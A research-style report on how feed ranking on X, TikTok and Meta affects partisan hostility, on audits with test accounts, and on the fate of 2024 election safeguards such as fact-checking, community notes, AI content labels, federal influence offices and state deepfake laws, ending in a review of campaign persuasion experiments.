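In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the order of posts in participants' ranked X feeds. Affective polarisation is hostility between supporters of opposing parties. A browser extension intercepted each feed and sent it to a language model, which checked every political post for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile, and they made up nearly 11% of what participants saw before any reordering.

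The experiment ran from 7 July to 14 August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and each of the 1,256 participants was in it for ten days. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. The day after this period ended, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

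People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party than their control group, and people who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American partisans. Both estimates are imprecise. Plausible values for the first range from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no difference on X, so few could have been trying to give the answers the researchers wanted.

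The experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, had no later follow-up, so its effects may not last. Participants who saw more hostile posts reported more anger and sadness while scrolling, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. The experiment included only people who identified with a party, used X on a computer and already had some politics in their feeds.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Political opinions | Hostility between parties |
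|---|---|---|---|
| Academics with Meta, 2020 | Ranking off | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | Ranking off | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | Ranking on | More conservative | No detectable effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts | Not measured | Down or up by about 2 degrees |

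These results conflict less than they seem to. The two tests of switching ranking off agree, although they took place on different platforms three years apart. The only real disagreement is about hostility, where the treatments were very different. Piccardi and colleagues cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91%, whereas people who change feeds on X still see posts from the partisan accounts they follow. Timing may also have mattered, because Piccardi's participants answered in the weeks when a gunman shot at Trump and Biden withdrew from the race, while the X feed experiment ran in the summer of 2023, when the news was calmer.

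Leaving a platform changes even more of what people see. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which deactivation reduced reported net votes for Trump, though the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

### Test accounts on TikTok

Experiments on real people show how a feed affects them, but are too slow and expensive to use for monitoring a platform throughout a campaign. Auditors instead create accounts with known habits and record what the platform recommends. TikTok suits this method because its users mostly watch whatever the app plays next.

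Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 such tests over 27 weeks. Each week they set up 21 phones to appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most of the new accounts first watched up to 400 videos aligned with one party and then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Three language models read the transcripts of the recommended videos and voted on which party, if any, each one favoured or attacked.

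In an audit of TikTok, accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.5% more material from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side, and most of that attacked Democrats. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers' own account of the project, reports that Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic material 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican material 5.8% of the time. The same team had earlier found that YouTube's recommendations leaned left.

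Republican videos may have been more popular, but none of the study's 48 models of what TikTok would have shown based on likes, comments, shares and follower counts produced a skew as large as the one observed. TikTok also has information that outsiders lack, such as how long people watch. An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), estimated that, to explain the skew, a hidden measure of this kind would need a gap between the parties 98 times as large as the gap in likes. That estimate is weaker evidence if the gap in likes was small, and the 50 biggest channels on each side had almost the same median number of likes (17.9 million for Democrats, 18.5 million for Republicans).

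Another possibility is that the system rewards attacks, whoever makes them. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (2025) analysed 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently drew more engagement, particularly on immigration and election fraud. If Republicans made more effective attack videos on current issues, a system that ignored party could still have favoured them.

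The two sets of accounts also started by watching different kinds of channels. The Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders, so TikTok may have treated the two sets as different kinds of viewer.

The labels could also have produced some of the skew. The researchers counted any anti-Democratic video as Republican-aligned, including a left-wing attack on Biden over Gaza. Foreign policy was one of the subjects on which Democratic accounts saw the most opposing videos. Only about 23% of the videos had a transcript, although the researchers found no significant partisan difference between those videos and a large sample of the rest.

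Ibrahim and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the skew came from TikTok's design or from how its system responded to the available videos. The OECD's headline, *TikTok Algorithm Systematically Favored Republican Content During 2024 US Elections* (2026), makes the result sound more like a preference than the evidence supports.

The skew may also have affected few videos per person. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, ran about 200 test accounts around the same election and found that TikTok rarely recommended politics. Even accounts that engaged only with news and politics received an average of 1.6 political videos and fewer than 0.3 news videos per session. If 11.5% means 11.5 in every 100 political videos, a Republican who saw that many political videos would have seen one more video favorable to their own party than a Democrat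 would about every five or six sessions. The accounts that had just watched 400 partisan videos probably received more politics than that, at least at first.

### Musk's posts and the feed on X

Ye and colleagues ran 120 test accounts on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024 and collected 9.79 million posts. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning politicians and news outlets, 30 followed right-leaning ones, 30 followed a balanced set and 30 followed nobody. The partisan accounts saw more of their own side and less of the other than the balanced accounts did. The accounts that followed nobody, which resemble new users' accounts, received recommendations that leaned right. A few very popular accounts dominated all the feeds.

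A recommender system that predicts reactions will tend to show posts that already attract them. If the most popular political accounts on X in October 2024 were right-leaning, a new user's feed would lean right even if the system had not been designed to favour anyone. The test accounts also never liked or replied to anything, whereas a real new user's feed would soon reflect their own activity.

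Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared reactions to Musk's posts with reactions to posts from other prominent political accounts between 1 January and 25 October 2024. They used a statistical method to find the point at which the figures jumped, and it identified 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Trump.

| Increase after 13 July | Musk | Other prominent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% |
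| Reposts | 238% | 152% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% |

In 2023, Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers raise the visibility of his posts after one of Biden's about the Super Bowl did better than his own. The 2024 figures are consistent with a similar intervention. Likes per view rose by about 46% on the other accounts but only about 20% on Musk's, as one would expect if X had started showing his posts to people who were less interested in them.

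The pattern could also have appeared because Musk suddenly became more interesting to people who did not like him. On 13 July a gunman shot at Trump, and within weeks Musk was one of the Trump campaign's largest donors. Attention to politics rose across the platform. Harris, whose account was in the comparison group, also took on a new role that month, when Biden withdrew and she ran in his place, but others in the group, such as Bernie Sanders and Tucker Carlson, did not. Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, adds that the researchers could not be sure they had every post because X restricted access to data. Joe Bak-Coleman of the University of Konstanz told Iyer that it was hard to know whether the pattern was intentional or "a quirk of a warped algorithm".

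Graham and Andrejevic also compared popular Republican and Democratic accounts. Republican accounts gained more views after mid-July, but they were already ahead on views before the endorsement, and there was no significant partisan difference in reposts. Graham considers the jump in Musk's figures further evidence of bias on X, alongside the feed experiments.

The rightward lean predates Musk's ownership, though he may have added to it in 2024. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that found Twitter gave priority to right-wing content after it introduced ranking in 2016. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender*, audited the platform around the 2022 midterms, before Musk's controversial changes, and found that its recommender increased right-leaning accounts' exposure to election rumours. Gauthier and colleagues' own experiment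 ended about a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

### Who controls the feeds now?

The 2024 audits measured TikTok while the Chinese company ByteDance controlled it. Congress had passed a law that year requiring ByteDance to sell the app or face a ban, partly because of fears that China would use it to influence Americans. TikTok signed a deal for a new American joint venture in December 2025, according to NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025). ByteDance keeps 19.9%, and users stayed on the same app, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026). Techdirt, which has harshly criticized the affair, describes the new controlling investors as friends of Trump.

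A change of owner does not by itself change TikTok's recommendations, but the skew that Ibrahim and colleagues found is no longer a safe guide to the platform in 2028. The new owners could strengthen the skew, or remove it without knowing what caused it.

Meta's users may also see more politics than they did in 2024. The company announced in January 2025 that it would resume recommending political posts on Facebook and Instagram, after several years of showing people fewer of them. It loosened its moderation rules at the same time, so its algorithms will have a wider range of political material to rank.

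A platform owner who wanted to help a candidate would have an advantage that no advertiser has, because the other side cannot change the ranking back. Users can leave, and more than 700,000 joined Bluesky, a rival to X, in the weeks after the 2024 election. Departures reduce the owner's audience, but the users most likely to leave are those who dislike the owner's politics, and they may have been the hardest to persuade.

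### Owners and outsiders

Outsiders can exploit a ranking system without the company's help. In the 2024 Romanian presidential election, thousands of bot-like accounts on TikTok promoted Călin Georgescu, a little-known pro-Russian candidate. If a platform counted replies five times as much as likes, an operator who knew this would buy fake replies.

Manipulation through fake accounts is easier to observe than an owner's change to a ranking weight, because it happens in public, through accounts that researchers can find and compare, and the platform usually has some reason to act against them. An owner's change leaves no such accounts to examine. Auditors can detect that a feed leans one way, as they did on TikTok and X, but the same lean could come from a deliberate order, a commercial decision about replies or the tastes of the users. Only the company's internal records, or an employee willing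 to talk, could show which it was. However, an owner's change affects so many people that test accounts may well detect its effect, whereas a small network of fake accounts in one county could go unnoticed.

Companies can also make audits harder without intending to. Ibrahim and colleagues attempted 567 tests but could use only 323, partly because TikTok's bot defences shut down some of their accounts. They had planned to collect data until after the inauguration, but had to stop when TikTok strengthened those defences after 11 November 2024. A platform that gets better at removing fake accounts, as critics want, will also remove more of the auditors' accounts unless it exempts them.

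Audits can still appear fairly quickly. Ye and colleagues published a first version of their audit within weeks of the 2024 election, and Ibrahim and colleagues did so in January 2025. On that schedule, the first audits of the 2026 midterms would only be starting to appear now.

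## Which safeguards of 2024 have gone, and what has replaced them?

The companies that rank political posts also decide which ones to correct, label or remove. Other safeguards in 2024 included federal offices that watched for foreign propaganda, state laws on deepfakes and AI developers' own rules. Some of these have since gone and others have expanded, but there is little evidence of how much harm any of them prevented in 2024.

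| Safeguard | 2024 election | 2026 midterms | Evidence that it limited harm in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional fact-checking on Facebook and Instagram | Yes, except for politicians' own posts | Ended in the US; community notes instead | Warnings work on people who see them, but nobody knows how many did |
| Community notes on X | Yes | Yes | Weak, because most false election posts studied had no visible note |
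| Labels on AI ads | Google and Meta required them | Nearly three quarters of known AI ads had none | Little |
| AI companies' limits on images of candidates | Common | Looser at OpenAI | Some, but other tools had no such limits |
| Researchers' access to platform data | Already much reduced | Still poor | Indirect at best |
| Federal offices tracking foreign influence | Four | Closed or cut back | Fast public warnings, with unknown effect on voters |
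| Limits on AI voices in robocalls | From February | Fines harder to collect | One large case, fine unpaid |
| State deepfake laws | About 20 states | 31 states, with some laws blocked | Little, because most were new |

### Meta's fact-checkers

During the 2024 campaign, Meta paid outside organisations to check posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. When they rated a post false, Meta added a warning and showed it to fewer people. But Meta did not let them rate politicians' posts, and politicians spread some of the year's largest false stories, including the one about pets in Springfield.

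In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the end of the company's fact-checking programme in the United States. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. The American programme stopped that April.

There is good evidence that such warnings work on the people who see them. Cameron Martel and David Rand reported in 2024 that fact-checkers' warnings cut belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who distrusted fact-checkers. How much voters lost in 2025 depends on how many false election posts carried a warning in 2024, and there is no good public figure for that. Since AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that Meta's fact-checkers rated in 2024, their departure probably matters more for ordinary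 falsehoods than for deepfakes.

In August 2026, 19 members of Congress called Meta's election safeguards inadequate, according to IANS's *US lawmakers slam Meta’s election safeguards* (2026). They objected to the end of fact-checking and to the company's growing reliance on AI.

### Corrections by volunteers

Meta replaced the fact-checkers with community notes, which X already used. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's. A note appears under a post only if people who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. This rule is the main answer to the charge of bias, because Democrats cannot attach a note to a Republican's post by themselves, however many of them rate it as helpful.

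People may also trust community notes more than a bare warning that a post is misleading, as Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues found in 2024 in an experiment with 1,810 Americans. The gain came mostly from the explanation in the note, and less from trust in volunteers. Professional fact-checkers could supply explanations too, so the finding supports giving reasons more than it supports replacing professionals.

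Thomas Renault and colleagues studied about 285,000 notes and found that a note cut a post's later reposts by almost half and made its author 80% more likely to delete it. But most sharing happens soon after someone posts, and they concluded that notes may arrive too late to reduce a false post's total spread by much.

Many false posts never get a community note. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that X publishes around 10% of proposed notes. To avoid bias, the system requires agreement across political lines, which is harder to reach on a claim about voter fraud than on one about a football score. It is therefore likely to be weakest on the most partisan subjects.

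In October 2026, NewsGuard checked false posts about the midterms on X and found that 93.1% had no Community Note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 190. Musk had promoted some of the unflagged falsehoods.

Two years earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading election posts on X. On 74% of them, users could not see the accurate notes that volunteers had proposed. The two figures don't show that X's system got worse, because the earlier sample included only posts that volunteers had already started working on.

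The best evidence on Meta comes from Indicator, a publication about digital deception. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Meta's three platforms between 4 October and 3 November. An AI model classified 1,669 of them, about 54 a day, as being about US politics, and Mantzarlis agreed with the model on 90% of a sample he checked by hand. Some notes corrected politicians, which professional fact-checkers could not do, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

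Meta reports that 1.4 million people have signed up as contributors and that they have produced more than 50,000 published notes, or about one for every 28 contributors. It also reports that more than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026. That figure covers notes on all subjects, and is little help in estimating how many false political posts went uncorrected.

In September, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that only 3% of the false Instagram posts debunked by one fact-checking site had community notes. The comparison favours professional fact-checkers, because the sample contained only posts they had chosen to check. They would probably have missed most of the posts in a sample chosen for having community notes. Even so, the 3% figure means that the volunteers who write notes have not taken over the professionals' work.

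Meta has suggested that its remaining work with fact-checkers in other countries could also end, according to *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026). The company began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026.

### Rules on AI posts and ads

All the large platforms had rules on AI content by the 2024 election. Google had required election advertisers to disclose synthetic images and voices since November 2023, and Meta introduced a similar rule in January 2024. YouTube and TikTok required creators to label realistic AI scenes, and TikTok also banned paid political ads.

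These rules mostly depended on uploaders being honest, and there is little sign that they changed much. New York University researchers found 71 labelled examples in the ad libraries, which could mean that few advertisers used AI or that few admitted it.

X's rules forbade media that might deceive people and lead to harm. When Musk shared the imitation of Harris's voice, Senator Amy Klobuchar complained that this broke the rules, but X left the post up. The rules therefore offered little protection against X's owner, who had one of the largest audiences on the platform.

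Platforms had also loosened some safeguards before the 2024 election, so those changes cannot explain any difference between 2024 and 2028. Musk cut much of Twitter's moderation staff after buying the company in 2022, and YouTube stopped removing false claims about fraud in past presidential elections in June 2023. YouTube went further in September 2025, when its parent company told Congress that YouTube would let creators banned under its old election and covid rules apply to return.

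### What the AI companies refuse, and what they mark

In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and X, signed a voluntary agreement in Munich to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Its commitments ran only through 2024.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates and Biden in the month before the election. This is the clearest evidence that any developer's rule had an effect, but many of those requests were probably jokes, and anyone ChatGPT refused could try Grok, which had been producing pictures of the candidates since August. OpenAI relaxed its rule in March 2025, and ChatGPT can now draw public figures unless they opt out.

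Developers also mark what their tools produce. They can attach a signed record to the file that names the tool, or add a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that software can detect but people don't notice. A screenshot doesn't carry the record, and many platforms strip it out on upload. Watermarks survive better, but a platform needs the right detector to read them.

Platforms often fail to tell users that content is AI-generated, even when the file carries a mark that identifies it. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with an attached record of its origin to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave users any sign that it was not real. Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos that autumn, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30%. Both tests used material from mainstream tools, but someone who wants to deceive voters can choose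 software that adds no mark.

Developers have begun to watermark text. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next word, and a developer can bias those choices slightly in a pattern that a detector recognises. Mike Masnick reported in Techdirt in August 2026 that Anthropic had begun to watermark text to comply with the European Union's AI Act and that Google appeared to be doing something similar already. He objects that the burden will fall on honest users and says the threat behind the law never really materialised.

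Text watermarks are of limited use in elections. A watermark is a statistical pattern, so a detector needs a fair amount of text to find it, and a social media reply may contain only 20 words. The operator of an AI swarm could also run an open model without any watermark.

### What researchers can collect

Outsiders had already lost most of their access to platform data by the 2024 election. Twitter ended free access for researchers in early 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle three months before the vote. With less data, outsiders can conclude less from an election with few reported incidents, although data access does not itself stop anyone from spreading falsehoods.

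Meta's notes are an example of how little access to data has improved. In March 2026 its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, noted that Meta had promised to publish data comparable to X's, which the Board understood to include the text and ratings of each note. On election day Meta's public page still linked to only about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis could collect a full month of notes because the page happened to expose a fuller data feed.

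Researchers who collect posts without permission risk a lawsuit. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, and a judge dismissed the case in 2024. X appealed, and Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of X's arguments. A final defeat for X would make collecting posts this way safer in 2028, but it would not restore the access that researchers had in 2016.

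### The federal offices that watched for foreign influence

On 24 October 2024, a video that appeared to show a man tearing up ballots marked for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, spread on X. County officials said the same day that it was fake. On 25 October the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect election systems, jointly attributed it to Russia. A week later they also attributed to Russia a video in which a supposed Haitian immigrant claimed to have voted several times in Georgia.

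The federal government has since closed or cut back the offices that did this kind of work. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda abroad, closed in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew it, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut its successor in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. That month CISA placed on leave staff who had worked on election misinformation, and it soon stopped funding a network that helped election offices share warnings of cyberattacks. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would largely dismantle the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core work elsewhere in her office.

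The administration's stated reason was that these offices had led to censorship. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order accusing the previous government of using the fight against misinformation to suppress speech it disliked. Rubio accused his department's office of spending millions of dollars to silence Americans. Gabbard called her center redundant and said the Biden administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech.

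The complaint has some basis. During the 2020 election, CISA forwarded reports of false posts to platforms, which decided whether to remove them. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Biden officials had pressed Meta to take down posts about covid. The Global Engagement Center had funded a British group whose ratings discouraged companies from advertising on some conservative American news sites. Two states and several social media users sued over such contacts, but the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that they had not shown that the government caused the platforms' decisions. The Court did not decide whether officials had broken the law.

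CISA had already stopped forwarding posts by the 2022 election. The joint statements of 2024 warned the public about foreign videos but did not order anyone to remove them. When the offices closed, voters therefore also lost these public warnings, although few people had objected to them.

The effect of the warnings is hard to judge. They came quickly, but nobody measured how many people who saw the ballot video also heard that Russia had made it. The county had also debunked the video before the warnings, without help from intelligence agencies.

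Local officials and companies now do more of the work of detecting and tracing deceptive election content. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) cites a report by the Los Angeles County registrar that someone used AI on footage of ballot counting during California's June primary to support claims of fraud. A registrar can recognise the room in the video but cannot find out whether a foreign government paid for it. AI companies can sometimes trace an operator, but only among their own customers.

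### Two federal commissions

The Biden robocall led to the quickest federal response of the 2024 campaign. A 1991 law forbids using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent, except in emergencies. On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. People who receive such calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law on purpose.

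The FCC's 2024 ruling that cloned voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 robocall law has lost some of its force. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided that judges in lawsuits under that law do not have to accept the FCC's reading of it. Most judges would probably agree that a cloned voice is artificial, but a campaign can now argue otherwise. The Court's 2026 decision on fines has also made the FCC more dependent on the Justice Department to collect them. And because the ruling concerns voices, it does not cover the chatbots that answered campaign texts in 2026. A single famous case is not enough to tell whether the ruling deterred anyone in 2024.

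In July 2024, the FCC proposed requiring television and radio stations to announce when a political ad contained AI material, but it never adopted the rule.

In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, rejected a request from the consumer group Public Citizen for a rule on deepfakes. The commissioners said that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban mainly covers candidates who pretend to speak on behalf of an opponent. An ad that names Paxton as its sponsor does not pretend to come from Talarico, even if a fake Talarico speaks throughout, so most of the deepfakes of 2026 probably fell outside the ban.

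In spring 2025 the FEC also lost its four-member quorum, which it needs to open enforcement cases or write rules. Shapanka writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that campaigns and AI developers have to work with outdated rules written for other problems.

### What state laws require

States, by contrast, have added safeguards. By June 2026, 31 states had laws on election deepfakes, according to *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (Kansas Press Association, 2026). California and Texas passed the first in 2019, and most of the others date from 2024 or later. Other counts are slightly lower. In August, for example, *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) put the number at 29.

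In 28 of the 31 states, the law requires disclosure, so a campaign can usually show a fake video of its opponent confessing to a crime if it adds a line saying that AI generated it. Louisiana, for example, requires a warning on certain ads that falsely depict candidates and on campaign calls that imitate a public figure's voice. In experiments, even a clear warning removed only part of a fake's effect, so these laws probably offer modest protection even when campaigns obey them.

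Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even with a warning. The Texas ban covers only the 30 days before an election, so it did not apply in June, when the ad against Talarico with the *Sound of Music* dress was already circulating.

Other states have no disclosure rule for AI political ads. Higginbotham (2026), in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri*, reported AI ads in races including the Kansas Senate contest and one for a Missouri House seat, and neither state required the sponsors to tell voters. In Massachusetts the House passed bills that the Senate did not take up until the midterm campaign was already intensifying. The state laws that do exist cannot explain much about 2024, when many were only months old, but they may matter more in 2028 if they survive in court.

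### The free-speech cases

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI-generated political content on 17 September 2024, weeks after criticising a parody of Kamala Harris that Elon Musk had shared. The parody's maker, Christopher Kohls, sued the same day. Judge John Mendez blocked one of the laws on 2 October in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), after it had been in force for only 15 days of the presidential campaign.

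That law, AB 2839, prohibited knowingly distributing certain deceptive election content with malice in the 120 days before an election. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* notes that in some cases the ban continued for 60 days afterwards. Parody was legal only with a label, and anyone who received a prohibited video could sue.

Mendez struck the law down permanently in August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California). He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them. But the law punished only fakes that harmed a candidate or undermined confidence in an election, not those that flattered a candidate. It also treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than ordinary users. American courts uphold a law that discriminates between kinds of speech in this way only if no less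 restrictive measure would achieve the state's aim.

Mendez thought several alternatives might work. California could have punished only lies about when, where and how to vote, or let only the candidates who suffered harm sue. He also pointed to fact-checking by other users, citing evidence from the plaintiffs' expert that Community Notes and Grok already worked as large-scale alternatives.

That part of his reasoning looks weaker after the midterms. NewsGuard's figures suggest that notes miss more than nine in ten false election posts, and Grok gave wrong ballot deadlines in 2024. The state bears the burden of proof, so such evidence could help the next state defending a ban. It would not answer the objection that AB 2839 punished hostile fakes and ignored flattering ones.

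California's other law, AB 2655, ordered large platforms to block deceptive videos of candidates. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Mendez struck it down because of Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. X was among the companies that challenged it, according to Spoto's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. The state appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the two sides filed their main arguments in January and March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a timeline by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

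Minnesota's deepfake law has survived so far, though no court has decided whether it violates free speech. The law makes it a crime to share a deepfake without the consent of the person shown, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, within 90 days of an election and in certain other periods. A state or local candidate who breaks the law must give up the nomination or office.

Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's copy of the Harris video. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend the law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). It ruled that Kohls could not sue because his videos carry a parody label and the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. Franson could sue because her copy had no label,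 so sharing it could be a crime, but she had waited 16 months to ask for a suspension and had voted for the law herself.

The state's defence included a Stanford professor's expert statement on the dangers of AI, which cited a nonexistent article. He admitted that ChatGPT had supplied the citation. The judge threw the statement out, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

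X filed a separate suit in 2025, arguing that the threat of prosecution would push platforms to remove lawful political speech. That December, Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed its Section 230 claim because, according to FindLaw, X had not shown standing, a sufficient stake in the matter to sue. She did not rule on X's free-speech claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X then amended its complaint. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state has asked the judge to dismiss the new version too, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution.

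The most recent ruling came on 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the midterms, when a federal judge found that Montana's law on AI campaign ads, like California's, discriminated between viewpoints and was too broad. A political committee had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers, and three candidates had complained to the state. The order, described in AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, protects only the committee and its treasurer, because the Supreme Court restricted wider orders in 2025. Everyone else in Montana still had to obey the law, while Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reported that the committee and its treasurer could go on using AI ads during the election.

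If courts keep ruling this way, narrow laws are the most likely to last until 2028. Powers Gardner and Cleland recommend punishing particular kinds of election deception regardless of the tool used, since any definition of AI soon becomes too narrow or too broad. A law against lying about the date of an election would cover robocalls like the Biden one, but it would leave nearly every deepfake of 2026 legal.

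### Washington against the states

The federal government may remove some of these laws before the courts do. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and called for a national law to override many of them. Under his proposal, states would keep control of some subjects, such as child safety, but election deepfakes were not on the list.

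Kohler (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, compares this dispute between the states and Washington with their dispute over who runs elections. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, campaigns in 2028 would face fewer rules on deepfakes than in 2026, and in some states fewer than in 2024.

Some members of Congress want a federal rule instead. A bill from Klobuchar and the Republican senator Josh Hawley would prohibit deceptive AI-generated images, audio and video of federal candidates. Another, from Klobuchar and the Republican Lisa Murkowski, would require disclaimers on AI ads. Neither had become law by the midterms. A federal ban would face the same free-speech objections that defeated California's. A disclaimer rule would have better prospects in court, because judges have long accepted that ads must name their sponsors.

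California's legislators were trying again in August 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026). A recent ad showed Newsom at the controls of a robotic party machine that chooses Xavier Becerra as the next governor. Few viewers would mistake that scene for real footage, so it might not have been covered even by AB 2839, which applied only to fakes that a reasonable person would believe.

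## Could any of this decide a presidential election?

Researchers have used field experiments to measure how well traditional campaigning changes votes. In these experiments, a real campaign contacts some randomly chosen voters and leaves others alone. The results are a natural baseline for AI content, which competes for the same voters' attention in the same weeks.

### What ordinary campaigning achieves

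*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reviews 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep conversations and advertising, and adds nine new ones. In the earlier experiments, contact in the two months before a general election changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with plausible values from −0.29 to 0.55. The paper's best guess is that a campaign persuades about one voter in 800, and its most optimistic estimate is one in 175.

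Joshua Kalla and David Broockman think that by autumn most voters have already heard what matters to them, and that party labels decide their vote. Campaigning does work when party labels don't separate the options. Contact changed votes on ballot measures by about three points, and canvassers from Working America, which worked with the researchers, raised support for a candidate in a Philadelphia Democratic primary by about 11 points. Early contact can also work in a general election, but its effect fades. Working America's canvassers won over voters in Ohio's Senate race in August 2016, but the effect was gone by election day.

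Working America was a partial exception. During the 2016 campaign, it ran experiments to find out which kinds of voters responded, then concentrated on them. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. The evidence is weaker because the researchers compared voters before and after contact instead of assigning them at random. But cheap automated conversations would make such testing much easier.

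The pollster Mark Mellman objected to field experiments for a different reason, arguing that they test doses too small to matter. He compared them to a health study in which one group eats a single potato chip. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested a much larger dose. During the 2020 campaign, the left-leaning nonprofit Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on online ads against Trump and for Biden in five battleground states. The voters it reached saw an average of 754 ads, and a randomly chosen control group saw none.

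The ads had no effect on overall turnout, but they raised turnout by about 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by about 0.3 among people who leaned towards Trump. Ballots are secret, so the researchers could not see whether anyone switched candidates. People who leaned towards a candidate were also not certain to support him, since Acronym's model gave the typical Biden leaner about a one-in-three chance of supporting Trump. Allowing for that, the turnout effect comes to roughly 900 votes for Biden among the 1.7 million people in the treatment group, spread over five states.

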